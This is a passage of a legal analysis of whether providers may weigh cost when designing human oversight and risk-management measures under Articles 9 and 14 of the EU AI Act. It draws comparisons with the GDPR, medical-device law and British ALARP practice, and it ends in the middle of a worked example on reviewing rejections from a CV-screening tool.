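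Article 50(2) is harder for a company to dismiss because it is in the same Act. It mentions the costs of implementation as well as technical feasibility, which suggests that "technically feasible" does not include cost. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) excuses it from building in a measure merely because of the price.

Even when a provision expressly mentions cost, an organisation cannot simply do whatever its budget allows. Article 25 of the GDPR mentions cost, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on that article that an organisation does not have to spend disproportionate sums if a cheaper measure is also effective. But the Board treats cost as something to consider when implementing data protection by design, not as a reason to leave it undone.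 This is close to the tie-breaker view. It would be strange if cost had more weight under Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not mention it, than under a provision that does.

The comparison also matters in practice because the GDPR and the AI Act often apply to the same system. An employer that uses a CV-screening tool processes applicants' personal data, so under the GDPR it may consider cost when choosing, for example, how to restrict access to their files. It cannot assume that the same applies to the oversight measures it must implement under the AI Act.

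### Does the silence exclude cost?

The strictest reading of Article 14 would ban any consideration of cost. Paragraph 3 lists risks, autonomy and context, with no phrase such as "among other things" that would allow further factors. Comparison with other laws supports this reading, since the legislator evidently had a standard formula for cost and did not use it here. The GDPR omits cost from its general duty in Article 24 but includes it in the more specific duties that follow, so its drafters seem to have decided article by article whether cost should count.

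But an omission can have several explanations. None of the main drafts of Article 14 mentioned the cost of oversight measures, so the negotiators did not consider such a clause and then delete it. The marking duty in Article 50(2) has a different history, because the Commission's original proposal contained no such duty for providers. The people who wrote one article may not have compared its wording with the other. And the principle of proportionality applies throughout EU law, whether or not an article mentions cost.

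Because the text is silent on cost, a company has no express permission to rely on it. The company must derive that permission from the word "proportionate", recital 64 or general principles, and reconcile any of these with the duty of effective oversight. However, the silence does not show that a provider must ignore prices when deciding how to meet that duty.

The structure of paragraph 3 also supports excluding cost when deciding how much oversight a system needs, but not when choosing how to provide it. The paragraph's list determines the amount of oversight, but the paragraph doesn't give complete criteria for choosing between built-in measures and measures for the deployer. Price is an obvious reason to prefer one solution when both would work. If a provider has two equally reliable ways to alert a radiologist to a doubtful result, making it buy the more expensive one would not protect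 patients any better.

### Choosing between effective measures

Some scholarship on Article 14 fits a tie-breaker rule, though it does not discuss prices. Griesel and Matschak, for example, ask whether the tools that help an overseer interpret an output must be state of the art. They find it hard to imagine that the legislator would accept outdated technology, but they concede that the wording might cover older tools if these still lead to correct interpretations. On that reading, a hospital supplier would not have to license the newest explanation software if an older, cheaper program helped radiologists understand the markings just as well.

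A cheaper form of oversight can also be better than an expensive one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets an overseer under Article 14 as someone who can intervene in a running system without taking part in every decision. On this reading, someone who must click "approve" each time but never exercises judgement is not an overseer. The paper adds that well-designed supervision may protect people better than the human involvement that Article 22 of the GDPR appears to demand for certain automated decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present.

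Oversight measures that cost the same can differ greatly in how well they reveal errors. Suppose a tool processes 2,000 job applications a week. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds approving each result needs almost 17 hours. In the same time, the recruiter could read 100 applications for ten minutes each and compare them with the tool's ranking. The employer pays the same wages for both, but only the second arrangement gives the recruiter a realistic chance of noticing that the tool misjudges, say, applicants with foreign degrees. Reading just 50 applications this way would halve the cost and might still reveal more than quickly approving all 2,000 results.

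However, sampling cannot replace every individual check. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* argues that many systems produce too many outputs for people to evaluate each one, so oversight has to rely on representative samples. It adds that people react slowly and may discover a harmful result too late, and concludes that human oversight helps only with systematic faults, and only if someone recognises the pattern. A weekly sample may show that scan-reading software performs badly on images from one type of machine, but it will probably not find the one patient whose tumour the software missed. Where a single error can do irreversible harm, a sample is not as effective as an individual check, so a tie-breaker rule would not let the hospital choose the sample to save money.

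A company also should not keep paying for oversight that does not work. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposed Act, notes that people often cannot judge the quality of algorithmic recommendations. It proposes relying on human monitors only where they are effective, and testing this empirically. If a trial shows that second readers merely repeat the software's findings, a hospital has a good reason to drop the second reading, regardless of its price. But the risk to patients remains, so the hospital and its supplier have to look for a measure that reduces it, such as having the radiologist read each scan before the software shows its markings.

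The main weakness of the tie-breaker rule is that exact ties are rare. Suppose a provider tests two interfaces by planting 100 errors in a set of results. Overseers find 80 of the errors with the first interface, which costs €50,000, and 82 with the second, which costs €200,000. If cost could decide only between equally effective measures, the provider would have to buy the second interface, and then a third at €1 million if it helped overseers find one more error. The rule would therefore require providers to adopt every technically possible improvement, a duty that Article 14 does not impose.

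Under a better version of the rule, the provider first works out how effective oversight has to be, using only the system's risks, autonomy and context. It may then choose the cheapest combination of measures that reaches this level. If overseers need to find at least 75 of the 100 errors, both interfaces are good enough and the provider may save €150,000. If they need to find 90, neither is good enough, and the provider cannot justify the first one by citing the price of a better one.

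Some disputes remain because the Act gives no such figures. One expert might put the required level at 75 and another at 85, and a provider will be tempted to choose whichever its budget can meet. Within this range of reasonable disagreement, Teichmann's test might have a legitimate use in deciding whether to add another measure when oversight already meets a defensible minimum. It would have no legitimate use for a measure that overseers need in order to notice serious errors at all.

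The required level of oversight can also change after the provider has chosen its measures. Griesel and Matschak point out that a system may become more or less automated during use, and call for regularly reassessing whether its oversight measures are still proportionate. Checking weekly samples may be the cheapest adequate measure while a CV-screening tool only suggests a reading order. If an update then lets the tool send rejections by itself, the provider has to reconsider whether weekly samples are enough, even if stronger checks would wipe out its savings.

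## Does the duty to reduce risk leave room for economic considerations?

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, leaves a little room for economic considerations, mainly in deciding how hard to search for risks and which control measures to add. It does not clearly permit a provider to leave a known risk in place because removing it would cost too much. The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Commission had once interpreted that phrase, in the context of medical devices, as excluding cost altogether. The final Act says "in as far as technically feasible", and scholars disagree about how much the new wording changed the duty.

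### How risk management affects oversight

Human oversight is one way of reducing risk, so a limit on the duty to reduce risk may also limit the duty to provide oversight. Article 8(1) connects the two duties by requiring providers to take their risk management into account when they meet the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight (European Commission, *Article 8*). Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) conclude in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that the standard for acceptable risk influences how much effort and money providers must put into meeting all of these requirements.

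Suppose a provider discovers that its CV-screening tool undervalues foreign degrees. The provider could retrain the model, add a display that alerts recruiters to unfamiliar qualifications, or instruct employers to check a sample of the rejections. The last two are oversight measures. Article 14 requires that recruiters be able to oversee the tool effectively, and Article 9 requires that all the measures together reduce the risk enough.

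Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, a consolidated text that shows no change by the Digital Omnibus, sets the order of these measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures "where appropriate". It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) compares this order to the one in an international guide for writing safety standards, which is safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

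Human oversight spans more than one of these levels. A weekly sample check is a control measure, and teaching recruiters about automation bias is training. The display is harder to place. It is part of the design because the provider builds it into the product, but like the guard on a circular saw, it leaves the hazard in place and only keeps it from hurting anyone.

Whether an oversight interface counts as design or as a control measure matters because the strictest wording applies only to design. A control measure need only be "appropriate", which gives providers more room to argue about cost and a reason to call an expensive interface a control measure. Article 14(3) weakens that argument, because its condition for built-in oversight measures, "when technically feasible", is almost the same as the wording of the design duty.

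### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's proposal contained no reference to reasonableness, benefits or cost in its rule on residual risk, the risk that remains after a provider has applied its safeguards. The Council and Parliament both softened the proposal, but in different places:

| Question | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
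|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Known and foreseeable | Those "most likely to occur" that design or information can "reasonably" reduce | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable", if design or information can "reasonably" reduce them |
| How far must design reduce them? | "as far as possible" | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
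| How low must the residual risk be? | "judged acceptable" | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| What must the provider balance? | Nothing specified | "appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements | Proportionate implementation; measures weighed against the system's benefits | "appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements |

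Parliament proposed two changes that would have been especially useful to a company arguing from cost or usefulness, but the final text contains neither. One added the word "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable", and the other was an instruction to weigh risk management measures against the system's potential benefits and goals. The negotiators may have thought "reasonably" superfluous, since nobody would defend an unreasonable judgement, but a provider now has to argue for a standard that was proposed and not adopted.

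The phrase that Parliament did get into the Act, "technically feasible", leaves less room for cost than it seems to, because a measure can be technically feasible and still ruinously expensive. The word "technically" even suggests that engineering sets the only limit, which fits the separate mention of cost in Article 50(2). The best argument for a looser reading is that the negotiators must have had a reason to change the earlier wording, "as far as possible". They kept that wording in Article 15(4), which, as Teichmann points out, applies it to the duty of providers to reduce the risk of harmful feedback loops in systems that go on learning after sale. The difference may be deliberate, or nobody may have revised Article 15 to match.

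Paragraph 3 of Article 9, which came from the Council, looks more promising for companies. It restricts the article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. A provider could argue that a risk falls outside the article if it is too expensive to reduce. Oddly, the risks that are hardest to reduce would then also be exempt from the test of acceptability, and the provider could sell the system without judging them at all.

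More plausibly, paragraph 3 limits providers' duty to risks they can influence. Schuett interprets other limits in the draft this way, such as the restriction to intended uses and foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider can warn an employer against halving the time its recruiters have for each application, but cannot prevent it. In any case, paragraph 3 defines the risks "referred to in this Article", so it does not narrow the risks that human oversight must address under Article 14.

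Under paragraph 4, providers must consider how the Act's requirements interact, so that they minimise risks more effectively while achieving "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. Teichmann sees this as support for weighing burdens against risk reduction. But his example concerns a conflict between two safeguards, since reducing bias can make a system less accurate. Oversight creates similar conflicts. An explanation beside every mark on a scan may help a radiologist interpret the output, but reading it may take time they would have spent looking at the scan. Paragraph 4 lets the provider find a compromise between such effects, but it does not mention the provider's expenses.

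### The medical-device precedent

The Commission took much of its 2021 wording from medical device law, where the phrase "as far as possible" had already caused a dispute. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reconstruct the dispute from the standards and the responses to them.

The EU directives on medical devices then in force required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain, the 2009 version of ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for such devices, treated this phrase as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable", which let manufacturers consider cost as long as they gave much more weight to reducing risk. The Commission objected in 2010. For the 2012 European version, the standards body and the Commission prepared a clarification that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

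The bodies that certify devices had to apply this rule, and in a 2014 paper their industry group reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. A manufacturer can nearly always add another alarm, sensor or round of testing, so if cost can never be a reason to stop, a certifier needs some other reason to approve the device.

Businesses still considered costs. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider the economic side of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". Manufacturers who followed this advice kept their cost analysis out of the file that the certifier read. The same could happen with human oversight. If a supplier of scan-reading software rejects a better interface because of its price but knows that the authority will not accept this reason, it may write that radiologists would find the interface distracting,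 and the authority would then have to assess an argument that played no part in the decision.

According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, certification assessors now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. They add that "state of the art" in the device sector seems to mean something close to current good practice in the industry. How far a manufacturer must reduce risks therefore depends on what other manufacturers do, even though the duty sounds unlimited.

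The 2017 regulation that replaced the directives keeps the phrase but defines it to mean that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Guidance on the ISO standard gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to cut tissue. Lowering its power would make it safer, but below a certain level the unit would no longer work, so the manufacturer does not have to lower the power that far.

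This definition covers the device's usefulness to patients and does not mention the manufacturer's profit, though the two can overlap. The ISO guidance recognises that a safeguard may make a device so expensive that it becomes unavailable and patients lose its benefits. It also warns manufacturers not to use economic practicability to justify unnecessary risk. A manufacturer that can show that hospitals would have to do without the device therefore has a much better argument for leaving out the safeguard than one that would only earn less.

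The precedent carries limited weight for the AI Act because it shows how the Commission once understood a phrase that Article 9 no longer contains. Fraser and Bello y Villarino inferred from the missing benefit-risk definition that the 2021 proposal was meant strictly, but that inference is somewhat weaker now that the phrase is gone. The episode is more useful as evidence of what happens when a rule forbids companies to mention a consideration they will take into account anyway.

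### The case for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino use this history to argue that the Act should openly allow providers to consider cost. They wrote during the negotiations and wanted to influence them, so their argument is as much about what Article 9 should require as about what it means.

Their main objection to "as far as possible" is that nobody can tell when a provider has complied. AI systems fail in unexpected ways, and there is always one more measure to try. This uncertainty conflicts with the Commission's promise of a proportionate burden. It also does little to build trust, because companies have to stop adding measures at some point and will do so without giving a principled reason.

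They propose reasonableness as the alternative, drawing on the law of negligence. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much less useful it would make the activity. The Principles of European Tort Law, a scholarly model for national liability rules, also include the availability and cost of precautions as factors. Courts rarely put exact figures on these factors and mainly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between precaution and risk.

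If a reasonableness standard applied to AI, a provider could ask whether a measure is worth its cost, since higher costs may reach the public as higher prices. It could also ask whether the measure makes the system less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino compare this to a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, which would prevent many accidents but defeat the purpose of driving. Finally, the provider could ask whether a risk is significant enough to justify spending limited resources on it.

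Weighing risks against benefits can also count against a company. A system whose dangers outweigh its benefits should stay off the market, even if its provider has done everything technically feasible to make it safer.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise several objections to their own proposal:

- People disagree about how to weigh costs, benefits and rights, and the answer depends on values as well as technical facts.
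- The European Parliament has called for the "utmost precaution" with automated decisions in justice and law enforcement, and cost-benefit reasoning might erode that caution.
- Even judges struggle with such decisions, and some critics think the "reasonable person" only disguises their personal preferences. Under Article 9, technologists would have to make the judgement before anyone had used the system.
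- Providers have a commercial interest in resolving every uncertainty in favour of the cheaper option.
- A strict phrase has symbolic value, because it warns careless companies that the regulator will not tolerate them.

They take the objection about technologists and their commercial interests seriously, but reply that the strict rule only hides the value judgement. If the state of the art determines how much risk is acceptable, large technology companies and standards bodies effectively make that decision. They cite Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. Standards bodies consist mainly of industry insiders and have little experience with fundamental rights.

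They propose giving risk more weight than cost and resolving uncertainty in favour of caution. As a compromise, they suggest "as low as reasonably practicable", the principle from which Teichmann takes the gross disproportion test. They also want regulators to give detailed guidance and affected groups to have a say in what counts as acceptable.

The argument about the dangers of an unlimited duty is convincing, but it gives a company less support under the final Act than it might hope. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" would be workable only if lawyers read it together with the other references to reasonableness in Parliament's version. The Act kept the phrase but dropped some of those references, including the most helpful ones. It also dropped Parliament's call to involve experts and outside stakeholders in the judgement "when relevant",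 so the safeguard against self-serving decisions is weaker than the one they had in mind.

### The dispute over the final text

David Schneeberger, Walter Hötzendorfer and Christof Tschohl wrote the chapter on Article 9 in the legal commentary *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke, 2024). Later scholarship cites them for the view that the Act abandoned the "as far as possible" standard and so opened the way to cost-benefit analysis. They are right that the wording of Article 9(5) no longer supports the strictest standard. But its removal does not establish which standard replaced it, and a legislator that wanted providers to compare costs with benefits would probably not have chosen the words "technically feasible".

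The reference to "reasonably foreseeable" risks leaves limited room for economic considerations, because a provider does not have to spend unlimited sums looking for unknown dangers. As a rule of thumb, Schuett suggests that organisations put more effort into foreseeing risks with greater potential impact. A provider might therefore test a CV-screening tool with a few dozen recruiters instead of a few thousand. But if the test shows that recruiters accept almost every ranking without reading the applications, the risk is known, and the cost of finding it no longer matters.

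The same scholarship also cites Chamberlain, who compares the Act's approach to risk with tort law. That article offers only indirect support, because it discusses the Commission's proposal, does not interpret Article 9, and recommends the tools of negligence law in general terms for balancing the benefits of AI against its dangers. Schuett counts it among works only loosely related to the risk management provision. Chamberlain also observes that the legislator had already weighed benefits against risks when it created the Act's categories, and that it permitted high-risk systems subject to restrictions. An authority could use this against a provider that wants to repeat that weighing to avoid one of the restrictions.

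In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for lacking an explicit analysis of risks and benefits, and calls it "unclear" whether a provider may trade one against the other. This is more cautious than the view often attributed to him, that the Act does not allow a system's usefulness to offset its risks. He wants the Commission, national authorities and courts to interpret the Act so that it balances risk reduction against the costs of regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported his research, though Ebers describes the work as independent.

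His main example is that some medical AI systems are highly accurate, but nobody can fully explain how they reach their results. The device regulation lets a manufacturer accept this opacity if the benefits to patients outweigh it. Scan-reading software may have to comply with both that regulation and the AI Act, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act allows the same trade-off. A radiologist who cannot understand why the software marked part of a scan is less able to oversee it, but a simpler program with explainable results might miss more tumours.

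This question is separate from cost. A supplier that keeps the opaque system because it finds more tumours is relying on a benefit to patients, while one that keeps it because developing an explanation tool would reduce profit is relying on a benefit to itself. A court could find that the word "acceptable" allows the first argument but not the second. Schuett's reading of the draft gives some support to this distinction. He thinks providers must weigh risks against benefits to decide whether a residual risk is acceptable, but that the answer cannot depend only on how much risk the provider is willing to take. Like Teichmann, he concludes that a provider must not deploy a system whose risk stays unacceptable.

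Ebers also uses a classification by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in which regulation can aim to eliminate all risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to balance the reduction against its costs. Coglianese calls the third the "feasibility approach", which shows that "feasible" can include affordability. Ebers places the Act under the fourth, but Article 9(5) combines an acceptable level of risk with feasibility, and it limits feasibility to what is technically possible.

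This combination raises the most difficult question about the final text, whether a provider may stop reducing risk once the residual risk is acceptable. Suppose recruiters already notice most wrongful rejections by a CV-screening tool, and the provider reasonably judges the remaining risk acceptable. A redesigned display would help them notice a few more, but at great expense. The provider can decline to build the display if acceptability ends the duty, but must build it if the design duty applies independently, because the display is technically feasible.

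Schuett's analysis of the draft can support either answer. In his diagram, a provider that finds a risk acceptable can document this and finish. But he also writes that a provider may judge a risk acceptable only after taking all the prescribed steps to the required standard. The Act's wording, that risk reduction through design "shall be ensured", favours the stricter answer. Read literally, though, it would oblige providers to adopt every tiny improvement and would bring back the uncertainty that troubled medical device certifiers.

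### The state of the art as a stopping point

The reference to the state of the art in Article 8(1) offers a way to limit the duty to reduce risk. In a draft request to the European standards bodies, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, the Commission defined the term as a developed stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience.

The definition doesn't settle whether standards have to follow the state of the art or themselves determine it, or whether the term refers to the best protection available or only to what competent companies usually do. In 2023, Schuett thought it was probably too early for any generally acknowledged state of the art in AI risk management. Standards may eventually fill the gap. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by a German technical association, describes a new standard, EN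 18228, that turns Article 9 into a structured process for identifying, assessing and controlling risks. A provider can use such a process to work out which questions to ask about an interface, but not necessarily how many errors overseers may miss.

Teichmann regards the state of the art as a benchmark that rises over time. A provider will struggle to call a remaining risk acceptable if comparable systems have solved the problem behind it. If nobody knows how to solve the problem, the provider can accept the risk for now but has to reconsider when a solution appears. For example, a supplier of scan-reading software might today lack a reliable way to show how certain the software is about each marking. Once competitors' products can do this, the supplier can no longer say that the risk of users trusting the markings too much is unavoidable.

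On this basis, a provider would have to adopt established design measures that reduce a known risk, but could decline further refinements once the residual risk is acceptable. This reading gives both "technically feasible" and "acceptable" a function without requiring endless improvement. It also takes cost into account indirectly, because a technique that almost no company can afford is unlikely to become established practice. The relevant cost is the cost to the industry in general, so a provider whose competitors have all built a better warning display could not use its own small budget as a reason to leave it out.

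## How high must a cost be before a measure may be left out?

The AI Act gives no figure, and the answer depends on which of three tests applies. Under a feasibility test, no cost is high enough. Under a cost-benefit test, a provider may leave out a measure once it costs more than the harm it would prevent. Under a gross disproportion test, the cost must be several times the value of that harm. The Act does not expressly adopt any of these tests, though scholars have argued for the second and third. The choice of test often matters less than the value a company assigns to the harm. Whichever test applies, a provider cannot use a cost calculation to justify oversight that does not work.

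### Three tests in one formula

Let C be the additional cost of a measure, B the monetary value of the additional harm it prevents, and F a factor fixed in advance. The provider must adopt the measure if C is less than F × B. Under the cost-benefit test, F is 1. Under the gross disproportion test, F is higher. If it is 3, for example, a measure that prevents €10,000 of harm is required if it costs less than €30,000. The feasibility test puts no upper limit on F, so comparing C with F × B no longer limits which measures the provider must adopt.

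| Test | The provider may leave the measure out if | What someone has to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Nobody can build it or carry it out | Technical possibility | No natural point at which to stop |
| Cost-benefit | It costs more than the harm it prevents | Cost and value of the harm | Undervalued harm leads directly to too little protection |
| Gross disproportion | Its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevents | Cost, value of the harm and the factor | Nobody has defined "gross" |

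A company that already checks some of a system's outputs has to compare the additional cost of checking more of them with the additional errors that those checks would reveal. If it looks only at the average cost of all its checks, it may not notice that the last ones reveal very few errors.

The feasibility test is closest to the wording of Article 9(5) on design, "in as far as technically feasible". It also has a practical advantage, since nobody has to say what a wrongful rejection or a missed tumour is worth. But it is much stricter than the other two tests. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the 1949 English case behind the gross disproportion test, the court called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes the passage in its guidance. Only reasonable practicability depends on comparing the risk with the sacrifice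 "in money, time or trouble".

### The economic reading of Article 9

Jan-Frederick Göhsl, an assistant professor of law in Münster, argues for the cost-benefit test in *AI Risk Management – A Law and Economics Perspective*. His publication list, Universität Münster's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2026), gives the journal as *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. The article covers risk management as a whole, but its argument would apply to oversight measures that a provider adopts to reduce risk.

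Göhsl begins with tort law, the law of compensation for harm. In its standard economic model, one party can prevent accidents and another suffers them. The first party should keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Göhsl treats the provider of an AI system as the party that can prevent accidents. Because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a measure is beneficial if it lowers either. A display that helps recruiters notice errors makes wrongful rejections less likely, and a quick way to reopen an application makes them less serious.

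Göhsl considers the law fairly clear on finding risks. Providers only have to identify "reasonably foreseeable" ones, and courts know reasonableness from negligence cases, so a provider should keep testing as long as the next test is worth more than it costs. He infers that a provider need not necessarily spend more on searching for serious dangers than for minor ones, which is hard to reconcile with his own model. If two tests are equally likely to reveal a fault, the one that might reveal a fatal fault has the greater expected benefit and justifies the greater expense.

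For risks that the provider already knows, Göhsl admits that the text is less clear. He reads "in as far as technically feasible" as a statement that providers should build safety into the design, and finds no standard in it for how much safety they must achieve. "Appropriate and targeted", the Act's description of risk management measures in Article 9(2), is too general to help. "Acceptable" could fit a cost-benefit test or the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). So he turns to the purpose of the Act and offers two arguments:

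- A stricter test would make providers pay for measures that cost more than the harm they prevent, which leaves society worse off.
- The expense could also stop useful systems from being developed, although supporting innovation is one of the aims in Article 1.

He accepts that a stricter standard might protect health, safety and fundamental rights better, but concludes that cost-benefit analysis is the only way to reconcile the Act's aims.

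This conclusion is too strong. A gross disproportion test also lets a provider leave out a very expensive measure with a tiny effect, so it still leaves room for innovation, though less. Article 1 also calls for a high level of protection, which is a reason to give harm more weight than cost. And if "technically feasible" sets no standard at all, it is hard to see why the legislator put it in the sentence that sets how far design must reduce risk.

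Göhsl himself says that the welfare argument holds only if somebody applies the test correctly. A provider that overlooks half the harm will stop at half the protection society would want. He also points to nuclear safety as a field that already uses a cost-benefit structure. In Britain, at least, this example favours the stricter test, because the nuclear regulator requires companies to show gross disproportion.

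### Usefulness as a second step

Göhsl adds a step that ordinary cost-benefit analysis lacks. After adopting every measure that is worth its cost, the provider would weigh the residual risk against the system's usefulness. A very useful system could then be sold despite a slightly higher residual risk that might keep a less useful one off the market.

His reason is that the high-risk category covers very different products, including AI in medical devices, AI in recreational boats and systems that help decide whether an employee gets a bonus. The Act's classification rules do not account for how useful each product is, so Göhsl thinks that usefulness can only be considered during risk management. He acknowledges that the structure of the Act may count against his argument, and he cites Ebers for the opposing view.

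The order of the two steps limits how far a company can use its software's usefulness to justify leaving out a measure. Suppose a better display would help radiologists catch errors made by scan-reading software, and the display is worth its cost. The supplier must then build it at the first step, however many lives the software saves. The software's usefulness matters at this step only if the display would reduce it, for example by slowing the software so much that a hospital could examine fewer patients. Göhsl counts such a loss as part of the measure's cost.

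The second step could count against a CV-screening tool, because Göhsl has usefulness to society in mind and much of the benefit of automated screening is wages the employer saves. To avoid this, the employer would have to show some wider advantage, such as faster replies to applicants or fairer selection than its recruiters managed without the tool.

Göhsl does not believe a provider can do all this with numbers. Providers often lack data for the particular setting and reliable measures of how a system performs there. Risks to fundamental rights involve value judgements, and methods for quantifying them are still at an early stage. Providers can also misuse numbers, for example by testing a system against several measures of fairness and reporting only the one that looks good, a practice he calls "metrics shopping".

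Göhsl therefore proposes that the provider quantify what it can, using several measures chosen in advance, and describe the remaining risks in words with tools such as checklists and risk matrices. Management would then decide whether the result is acceptable and record why. This is sensible, but it loses much of the precision that made the cost-benefit test attractive. Once management has to weigh €60,000 against an unquantified risk of discrimination, the rule that C must be below B no longer gives an answer. Göhsl does not expect harmonised standards to provide one either, since they will probably be too general to set thresholds for individual systems.

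### Teichmann's stricter alternative

Teichmann derives the gross disproportion test by comparing the Act with a scale from safety regulation. The top of the scale covers risks that nobody should have to tolerate, which he matches with the practices the Act bans. The bottom covers risks that people broadly accept. He places high-risk AI systems in the middle, where a risk is tolerable only if the provider has reduced it until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

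Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same scale but does not base the duty to reduce risk on it. Under its guidance *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reissued in October 2025, a company must reduce every risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whichever band it falls into. A cheap improvement may be compulsory even when the risk is already broadly acceptable, and a risk can remain unacceptable after the company has done everything reasonably practicable. The Act's "high-risk" label therefore does not mean that a gross disproportion test applies.

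Teichmann also claims that "as far as possible", the phrase Article 15(4) uses for systems that keep learning, means the same as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The dispute over medical devices contradicts him, because the Commission objected to the 2009 ISO standard for treating the two expressions as similar.

Teichmann also uses two different standards in the sentence where he makes the claim. He explains the phrase first as reducing risk to the furthest "reasonable" extent, and then as acting in line with "technical possibility". The decision in *Edwards* depended on the difference between the two. An alarm that costs €5 million and prevents one minor injury is technically possible, but few people would call it reasonable.

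Gross disproportion may still be a good test, but Teichmann cannot derive it from the phrase "as far as possible", which in any case no longer appears in Article 9. The better argument is the practical one that a company usually knows its own costs far better than the losses of the people affected, and a factor above 1 leaves a margin in case it underestimates those losses.

### How British regulators use disproportion factors

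Teichmann does not give the ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Britain has had the test since *Edwards*, and its regulators have not settled on a ratio either. HSE has no formula, and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Its inspectors decide case by case, on the principle that a greater risk justifies a higher ratio.

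The figures people cite come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England. In 1987, HSE suggested to the inquiry that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to members of the public, it suggested a factor of about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. HSE still describes these numbers as rules of thumb, and ONR repeats them.

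HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* illustrates such a factor with a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, most of them slightly or for a limited time. HSE values a death at about £1.34 million and a slight injury at £300, in 2003 prices. Multiplying the total value of the deaths and injuries by the annual probability and the plant's remaining life of 25 years gives an expected harm of £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, so the company might reasonably spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. A company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

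The checklist also restricts what a company may count as costs and benefits. The company may count the costs of installation, training, operation and any lasting loss of production, but not those of a luxury version of the measure, and it must subtract whatever the measure saves. It must count as benefits all reductions in risk to workers, the public and the wider community. An employer that followed these rules could count its recruiters' time but would have to deduct the value of good candidates it no longer loses. It would also have to count the losses that applicants would avoid.

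HSE accepts only costs that fall on the company that owes the duty. This restriction would be awkward under the AI Act, because Article 14 lets the provider choose a measure that the deployer then carries out and pays for. If the British rule were applied strictly, a software supplier could not defend weak instructions by citing its customers' wage costs. A court might find this too rigid, since someone has to pay those wages, but it would at least ask whether the provider was trying to save its own money or its customers'.

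The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) says that a company with many similar items of rail equipment has to judge a precaution item by item, not by the total cost across all its sites. By analogy, a hospital group with 50 clinics could not refuse a €2,000 warning display because installing it in every clinic would cost €100,000. It would have to compare €2,000 with the benefit to patients at one clinic.

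British regulators also limit the role of the calculation. ONR treats gross disproportion as mainly a matter of reasoned argument. A company must explain what more it could do and why it should not have to. Figures may support this argument but are never sufficient alone. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant. A calculation also cannot justify an intolerable risk or override another legal duty, and it can justify departing from established good practice only if the alternative is at least as effective.

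The gross disproportion test has critics in Britain. In *Baker v Quantum*, a case about workplace noise, a UK Supreme Court judge called it an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that speaks only of what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the passage and reports that an official review of nuclear regulation, published in November 2025, proposed replacing gross disproportion with a plain test of proportionality. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government blamed a culture of risk aversion for stretching ALARP beyond what is proportionate, and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry.

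Lawyers who want to bring the test into the AI Act would therefore be relying on a concept that is still hard to define in the country it comes from. The numbers used with it also concern deaths, injuries and radiation, and no regulator has proposed a factor for unfair rejections or mistaken credit scores.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A CV-screening system rejects 20,000 applicants a year, 800 of them wrongly. A recruiter takes 6 minutes to review a rejection and recognises half of the errors they see. At €40 an hour, each review costs €4. The employer could have recruiters review every rejection, or only the 5,000 with the lowest confidence scores, which include 480 of the errors.

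| Arrangement | Rejections reviewed | Cost per year | Errors corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial review | 5,000 | €20,000 | 240 | about €83 |
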